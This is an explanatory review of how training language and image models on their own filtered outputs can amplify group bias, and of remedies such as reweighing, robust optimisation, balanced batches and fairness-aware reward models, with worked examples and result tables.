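Repeated training on a model's own text can increase bias even without selection. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Over five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing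 three human-written examples.

To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the accuracy on women's biographies from the accuracy on men's. The equal-opportunity gap combines these differences:

gap = √(average over professions of the squared difference)

Squaring stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. The table shows the gap in percentage points and the model's percentage score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each round continued training the previous round's model, starting from round 0, which is the model after its first training on human biographies.

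| Round | Seeded, gap | Seeded, MMLU | Few-shot, gap | Few-shot, MMLU | Human text only, gap | Human text only, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

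In the seeded version, the model's errors often followed existing stereotypes more closely. At the start, it recognised female nurses 9 points more accurately than male nurses, and by round 5 the difference was 43 points. However, the difference for interior designers shrank from 30 points to 21.

The few-shot gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value, but this is not good evidence of recovery. Accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72% over the five rounds, and MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. A model that can no longer tell two professions apart may treat men and women equally only because it gives everyone the same answer.

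### Does bias worsen before ability?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first seeded round supports this, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU hardly changed. But over the next two rounds, MMLU fell by more than 6 points while the gap stayed about the same. One profession, attorneys, accounted for more than half of the first-round increase in the average squared difference. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the change between rounds is due to chance.

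Four additional rounds of training on human text alone lowered the MMLU score to 34.6, almost as low as the 33.8 that seeded training reached after the same number of rounds. Prolonged training on biographies, rather than the synthetic text, therefore probably caused most of the seeded version's loss of general knowledge. The gap did not grow with human text alone, which suggests that the synthetic text caused the increase in bias.

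The best support for the conclusion comes from runs that restarted from an earlier model each round instead of continuing from the latest one. After five rounds, the gap had reached 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while MMLU scores were still 39.1 and 37.3. Restarting therefore protected general knowledge much better than fairness.

The researchers also cite improving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a sign that bias can grow unnoticed. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so it may have improved only because the synthetic biographies became more predictable. They acknowledge that filtering could substantially change the results. It could reduce or increase the bias, depending on which biographies pass.

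### Why faithful sampling limits feedback

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain when such loops amplify bias. They consider a model that repeatedly trains on a growing dataset. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If the model's outputs never differ from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, the total amplification is at most

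(m + k) / m × δ

The formula follows from how the data is mixed. Let e be the dataset's long-run excess bias. Model-labelled examples eventually make up k/(m + k) of the data, and their excess bias is at most e + δ. In the worst case, e = k/(m + k) × (e + δ), so the model's excess bias, e + δ, equals (m + k)/m × δ. The limit is 2δ if the model labels half the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%.

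δ is small only when the model's outputs resemble samples from the training data. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of female health workers that give no clue to their profession, with two thirds labelled as nurses and the rest as doctors. A model that samples its labels would label about two thirds of the women as nurses, preserving the original balance. A model that always picks the most likely label would label all of them as nurses, and the next model would learn from those labels.

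Taori and Hashimoto observed strong amplification when δ was large. They took a set of images of people doing activities and selected the activities for which 60–80% of the labels were "woman". The first model labelled 90% of these people as women, compared with 70% in the data. The share rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels.

The researchers tested GPT-2 with two ways of generating text, sampling from the model's likely tokens and beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Beam search also made toxic text less common, so amplification doesn't always make outputs worse.

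Reward selection violates the condition for stability because it is meant to make the selected answers differ from ordinary samples. The effective δ is therefore large even if the model copies its training data perfectly. In the example, where a group has a 10% share and half the acceptance rate of the others, the first filter lowers that share by almost 5 percentage points.

Human data can limit the decline. Suppose half of each round's training data is human data in which the group keeps its original 10% share, and the other half is filtered model output. If the ratio of acceptance rates stays constant, the group's share of the whole training set settles at about 6.7%. Without the human data, it would approach zero. These figures are inferred from the filter's arithmetic, because neither Taori and Hashimoto nor Proskurina and colleagues selected outputs by reward, and the gender experiment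 with a reward filter ran for only one round.

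## How does it differ from reweighting or curating data for fairness?

A reward filter changes the balance between groups as a side effect of selecting for quality. Fairness reweighting changes that balance on purpose. Both give some training examples more influence than others, so one weighted loss describes them:

loss = sum over examples of w × (−log m(y | x))

Here m is the model in training and w is the example's weight. Under a threshold filter, w is 1 if the answer's score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Under a fairness method, w depends on a person's group and often on a label, such as whether an employer hired that person.

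As with reward selection, ideal training would multiply each answer's probability by its weight and rescale the results to sum to one. If every answer to a prompt has the same weight, the weight cancels, so doubling the weight of all prompts from one group doesn't change the ideal result. Doubling the weight helps only because real models have limited capacity and data, and would otherwise fit the larger groups first. Ideal training changes which answers the model gives only if the weights differ between answers to the same prompt, as they do under a reward filter or a fairness method that uses labels.

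### Reweighing by group and label

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing for classifiers that learn from past decisions. Their aim is a dataset in which the label is statistically independent of the group, while the overall share of positive labels stays the same. Each example gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

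The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

For example, a company's records might show that it hired 40 of 60 applicants from group A and 10 of 40 from group B.

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Group A, not hired | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
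| Group B, hired | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Group B, not hired | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

The hiring rate was 67% in group A and 25% in group B. With the weights it is 50% in both, and the groups still make up 60% and 40% of the data.

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate or drop examples until each of the four categories reaches its weighted number. A more intrusive method, massaging, changes labels. Here it would turn ten of group A's hires into rejections and ten of group B's rejections into hires, starting with the borderline cases.

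Deleting the group attribute is less reliable, because other attributes can stand in for it. In a test on American census data, classifiers predicted a high income for men more often than for women. The gap was 16.5 percentage points when the data included sex and 16.7 when it was left out. On Dutch census data, however, deleting the attribute cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

Unequal weights also make training noisier. A weighted dataset is worth roughly

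(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

equally weighted examples, which is 83 for the 100 applicants above. A filter that accepts 37% of answers leaves 37 out of 100, so reweighing can waste less data than filtering. It becomes much noisier when a category is nearly empty. If group B had one hire and group A had 49, that single person would get a weight of 20 and supply half of group B's total. If group B had no hires, the formula would divide by zero. Neither method can supply examples that are absent, which for a reward filter is the coverage problem.

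### When group labels are missing

Reweighing requires everyone's group. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does not. It trains the model to do well under the worst weighting in some permitted set:

minimise over models the maximum, over permitted weights, of the average of w × loss

In a simple version, the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α. The worst weighting then puts all the weight on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. With α = 20% and 100 examples, the 20 examples with the highest loss get a weight of 5 each. Any group that makes up at least 20% of the data has an average loss no higher than this worst case. Reducing the worst case therefore lowers the limit on that group's average loss, even if the trainer doesn't know who belongs to it.

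| Method | What determines the weight | What the trainer must know | Effective examples out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter, 37% acceptance rate | The answer's score | A reward model or verifier | 37 |
| Reweighing, hiring example | Group and label | Everyone's group and label | 83 |
| DRO with α = 20% | The model's current loss | The smallest group size to protect | 20 |

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, discuss a 2018 study by Hashimoto and others that used distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to keep a minority from suffering high losses and abandoning a service. They object that DRO protects whoever is worst off, and those people may not belong to the group that suffered discrimination. Mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so in self-training DRO could concentrate on wrong answers that passed the filter.

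A correctness filter has nearly the opposite effect from DRO, because it favours prompts that the model already solves.

### Chains of models and representative batches

Wyllie and colleagues studied how training image models on earlier models' outputs affects different groups. In one setting, a generator trained on real pictures supplies the images, and each new classifier learns from labels that the previous classifier assigned. In the other, each new generator also learns from the previous one's images.

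The experiments used four datasets. In ColoredMNIST and ColoredSVHN, the classifier separates digits below 5 from the rest, and the groups are colours. In CelebA, it predicts whether a face is labelled "attractive", and the groups are genders. In FairFace, it predicts gender, and the groups combine race and age.

Two measures of unfairness matter here, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

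In the chains of classifiers, accuracy on the two datasets of digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On ColoredSVHN, both measures of unfairness rose by about 0.2. FairFace accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations. The CelebA classifiers were close to chance from the start, because the generator misrepresented the original data.

Chains of generators did more damage. Their images became useless for training classifiers after 15 generations on ColoredMNIST, after five on ColoredSVHN, and within five on the two face datasets. On CelebA, the minority group eventually disappeared from the images. But the groups did not always become unequal, since the ColoredMNIST images converged on a shape like an 8, which made one class dominant but left the colours balanced.

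A developer could easily miss this decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the equalized odds difference was zero. Reward-filtered training carries the same risk if the judge is an earlier version of the model.

Their remedy, STAR, builds training batches with equal quotas for every combination of group and label. For a batch of size b, it draws b + r candidates, where r is usually a quarter of b, and labels them with the classifiers. It fills each quota as far as it can, then completes the batch with random candidates from the rest of the pool.

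The limited pool restricts how far STAR can balance a batch. For example, a batch of 100 might be selected from a pool of 125 candidates, with 60, 34, 25 and 6 in its four categories. STAR takes 25 from each of the first three categories and all 6 from the last, then fills the remaining 19 places mostly from the largest category. The smallest category rises only from 4.8% of the pool to 6% of the batch.

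In the chains of classifiers, STAR significantly reduced both measures of unfairness, equalized odds difference and demographic parity difference, on ColoredMNIST, ColoredSVHN and CelebA. It also raised accuracy on ColoredMNIST. After generation 15 on that dataset, however, the equalized odds difference grew while the demographic parity difference kept falling. The equalized odds difference counts errors against the original labels, so a classifier that gives the groups more equal outcomes than those labels do appears to make more errors.

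STAR did not improve fairness on FairFace. The original dataset is fairly balanced by race, but the generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups, and the quotas could not make up for that.

In the chains of generators, on all four datasets, applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it to the classifiers. On ColoredMNIST and CelebA, applying it to the generators also made the classifiers fairer but less accurate. Applying it only to the classifiers often did no better than not using it at all.

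The result reversed in a ColoredMNIST test where real images made up half of the generators' training data. Wyllie and colleagues drew the real images in proportion to the previous classifier's predictions, to imitate people leaving a system that serves them badly. Applying STAR to the classifiers then worked much better, because fairer predictions also made the next batch of real data more balanced.

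With the quotas, examples from a small group can be reused across many generations, which exposes them to more labelling errors and may speed up their collapse. The experiments represent a worst case, since all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model. They used images and no reward filter, so they support using quotas in a self-training loop but don't show how much quotas would help a language model.

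### Reparation and equal treatment

STAR simulates algorithmic reparation, which Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Reparation aims to redress past discrimination, so it may deliberately favour marginalised people, especially those who belong to several disadvantaged groups. In predictive policing, for example, it could mean giving less weight to records from over-policed communities, requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone, or abandoning the system. Its supporters distrust the recorded labels and reject the idea that equal treatment necessarily leads to equity.

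The rival aim is to treat people alike whatever their group. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes one form that requires similar treatment for similar individuals and another that forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Reweighing conflicts with the spirit of both, because it gives a successful applicant in group B a weight of 2 and one in group A with identical qualifications a weight of 0.75.

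But equal treatment is hard to apply. The first form requires an agreed measure of who is similar, and choosing that measure is a question of fairness too. The second requires knowing people's true qualifications, which the data may record with bias. If arrests are more common where there are more police, treating people with the same arrest record the same way passes on the inequality in policing.

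Reparation also depends on assumptions. Chouldechova and Roth note that correcting biased data requires knowing how the bias arose or what unbiased data would look like. Reparation causes an immediate, visible loss of accuracy, which is worthwhile only if one believes the model shouldn't reproduce the observed world. Wyllie and colleagues accept that no mix of groups is objectively correct. They say they used equal quotas only as a simplification, and they don't claim that their results amount to justice.

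A compromise is to equalise some statistic across groups, such as the rate of positive predictions, as reweighing attempts to do. This guarantees something only about the average member of each group. The choice of statistic also matters, because except in trivial cases, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of positive predictions all at once.

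### Filters that remove minority dialects

Developers also curate data to remove toxic or low-quality text, and this can harm the groups that fairness methods try to protect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 language-model pretraining datasets. A classifier found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in any dataset. The lowest share, 0.0009%, was in FineWeb-Edu, which is strictly filtered for educational text.

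One of the collections, C4, exists with and without a filter that removes documents containing words on a block list. Comparing the two versions shows that the filter removed about 37% of the documents classified as AAL but only 8% of all documents.

Newer filters use models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web pages, and 13 gave lower average scores to pages classified as African American Language (AAL) than to pages in mainstream English. Many quality filters score a page by its resemblance to a chosen set of good texts, as *AboutMe* (2024) explains, so the choice of reference texts can favour one style of English. But that choice can't fully explain the lower scores, because two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference.

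The classifier's errors make these results less certain. Native speakers of AAL checked some of the C4 documents and found features of AAL in only 23% of those the classifier had labeled AAL with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The test of the 16 filters used pages labeled with at least 80% confidence, so some filters may have been rejecting junk rather than AAL.

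Removing the filters would not be a simple solution either, because the block list removed many texts that the native speakers considered stereotypical or inappropriate for a model to write. About a quarter of the AAL texts it left in C4 still reinforced stereotypes.

Evidence from trained models supports the same conclusion. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several ways of making models less toxic, including fine-tuning on text judged non-toxic. The models became worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse for text that was in African American English or mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The paper attributes this to toxicity datasets in which such language is associated with the toxic label. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites this result and a second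 study that reached the same conclusion, and adds that toxicity filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic text.

Fine-tuning on text that a classifier accepts is a form of threshold filtering. A reward model that wrongly scores dialect as low quality could therefore do the same kind of damage.

### How a reward filter can undo reweighting

If a trainer reweights a dataset for fairness and then applies a reward filter, each category's effective weight is its fairness weight times its acceptance rate. In the hiring example, if the reward model was trained on the same past decisions and gives higher scores to examples that fit the old pattern, the filter would offset some of the reweighting.

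| Applicants | Weighted number before the filter | Acceptance rate | Weighted number after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Group A, not hired | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Group B, hired | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Group B, not hired | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The hiring rate is 24/36, or 67%, in group A and 6/24, or 25%, in group B. These are the original rates, so the filter has cancelled the reweighing. The rates stay equal after filtering only if the ratio between the filter's acceptance rates for hired and rejected applicants is the same in both groups.

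Calculating the weights after filtering avoids this problem but makes training noisier. Without weights, the filter would keep 32 successful and 8 unsuccessful applicants from group A, and 3 successful and 27 unsuccessful applicants from group B. Reweighing these 70 people brings both groups' hiring rates back to 50%, but the three successful applicants from group B get a weight of 5 each. The 70 examples are then only about as informative as 34 equally weighted ones.

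More generally, Chouldechova and Roth report that systems built from fair components often fail to be fair as a whole. The unfairness is easier to predict in pipelines that accept a person only if every stage does, because the unfairness of the stages multiplies. If each of three stages accepts one group at 90% of the other's rate, the pipeline accepts that group at about 73% of the other's rate.

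### Separate thresholds and quotas

Another option is to give each group its own acceptance threshold. In the earlier example, one group's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation lower, so a filter that accepts 10% of other answers accepts 6.3% of that group's. Lowering the group's threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation makes the rates equal.

The effect on quality depends on why the scores differ. If the group's answers are worse, its accepted answers will average a quarter of a standard deviation below the others. If the reward model just scores them too low, the accepted answers will be equally good. In that case, the common threshold held the group to a higher standard, because its accepted answers averaged 1.97 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.75 for the others.

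With a verifier, a lower threshold would mean accepting wrong answers, so a quota has to be met by sampling more. In the earlier example of a group that supplies 10% of the samples but passes at half the others' rate, doubling the group's samples restores its 10% share of the training set and raises the total number of samples by 10%. Counting each of the group's accepted answers twice requires no extra samples, but it yields half as many different answers as doubling the samples. If the group's prompts are harder for the model, the extra samples can also bring in a higher proportion of cheats.

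Separate thresholds require group labels and don't correct the reward model's errors within each group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) also cites work showing that such thresholds can't achieve the best combination of accuracy and fairness and may violate other definitions of fairness.

### Training a fairer reward model

Choi and colleagues instead build fairness into the reward model. Their method, FARO, adds a penalty to the usual training if the model's average probability of ranking a pair of answers correctly differs between groups, and increases the penalty while the difference exceeds a set tolerance. Other versions compare groups separately for correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, or among people who share a permitted attribute such as age.

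The reward models were trained on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records each participant's background, and tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The ambiguous questions give too little information to choose a person, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table compares each language model's own answers with the options that the first version of FARO scored highest.

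| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the tests did not include an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may have come from the preference data rather than the fairness penalty.

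Choi and colleagues also used FARO for best-of-10 selection on prompts that mention demographic groups. For Gemma, FARO's three versions reduced toxicity to between 19% and 46% of the level without selection. For the other two models, toxicity stayed above 90% of that level.

The theory limits the increase in unfairness from fine-tuning to at most √(2 × KL divergence). This limit exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between two rates, once the divergence passes 0.5 nats. Best-of-4 sampling can reach 0.64 nats, so the limit is of little use for strong selection. The guarantee for the reward model also weakens when the smallest group has few examples.

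FARO also suits best-of-n better than a threshold filter. Its penalty depends only on differences between two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't correct a reward model that scores all answers to one group's prompts too low by the same amount. This bias doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it can cause a single threshold for all prompts to reject more of that group's answers.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses differences between kinds of data without using group labels. The paper's ordinary reward model scored rejected answers about helpfulness at −2.26 on average, higher than the −4.15 average for preferred answers about harmlessness. A filter that ranks answers across all prompts would therefore keep mostly helpfulness data.

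Their method looks at each pair's margin, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, and rewards the model for having even margins. One measure of evenness is

(sum of margins)² / (number of pairs × sum of squared margins)

which is 1 for margins of 2 and 2 and 0.8 for margins of 3 and 1. Adding this measure to the training objective made scores for the two kinds of data more alike, and accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed, at 73.6% compared with 73.8%. When Ouyang and colleagues used the reward models to select answers, the fairer ones also picked better answers from the same number of samples.

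"Fairness" in this work mainly means evenness across types of data, such as long and short answers. In a brief check on social bias, the ordinary reward model tended to give higher scores to more stereotypical sentences, and the difference was smaller with the new method. Because the method doesn't use group labels, it can't target a particular group.

### Filtering for fairness during generation

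*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a fairness reward while the language model is still writing. In the main test, the language model writes several candidate continuations of 128 tokens, a reward model scores them for bias, and the four best continue to the next segment. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring answer. This resembles repeated best-of-n selection within a single answer, and it works with models available only through a paid interface.

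The reward model's training data came from answers to prompts about religion, gender, age and race. GPT-4 scored how stereotypical each answer was, and the most and least biased answers to each prompt formed a pair. Human annotators then checked the pairs with a large difference in score, which left 4,195 pairs.

With Llama-3-8B, BiasFilter reduced bias scores by about a third or more when the model continued a text, for example from 15.8 to 9.3 for gender. It helped less in conversation, where the score for age fell only from 19.4 to 19.1. With GPT-4o, the gender score for continuing a text fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Fluency and variety mostly stayed the same or improved. But GPT-4 also scored the final answers, so the filter may partly have learned to favor text that GPT-4 scores well.

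The method adds computation to every answer. With eight candidates per segment, the model generates up to eight times as many tokens, and the reward model must score every candidate. Fine-tuning on the selected answers could move this computation to the training stage, as with ordinary best-of-n, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The fine-tuned model would also learn anything else the reward model rewards besides reduced bias, such as the use of one dialect.
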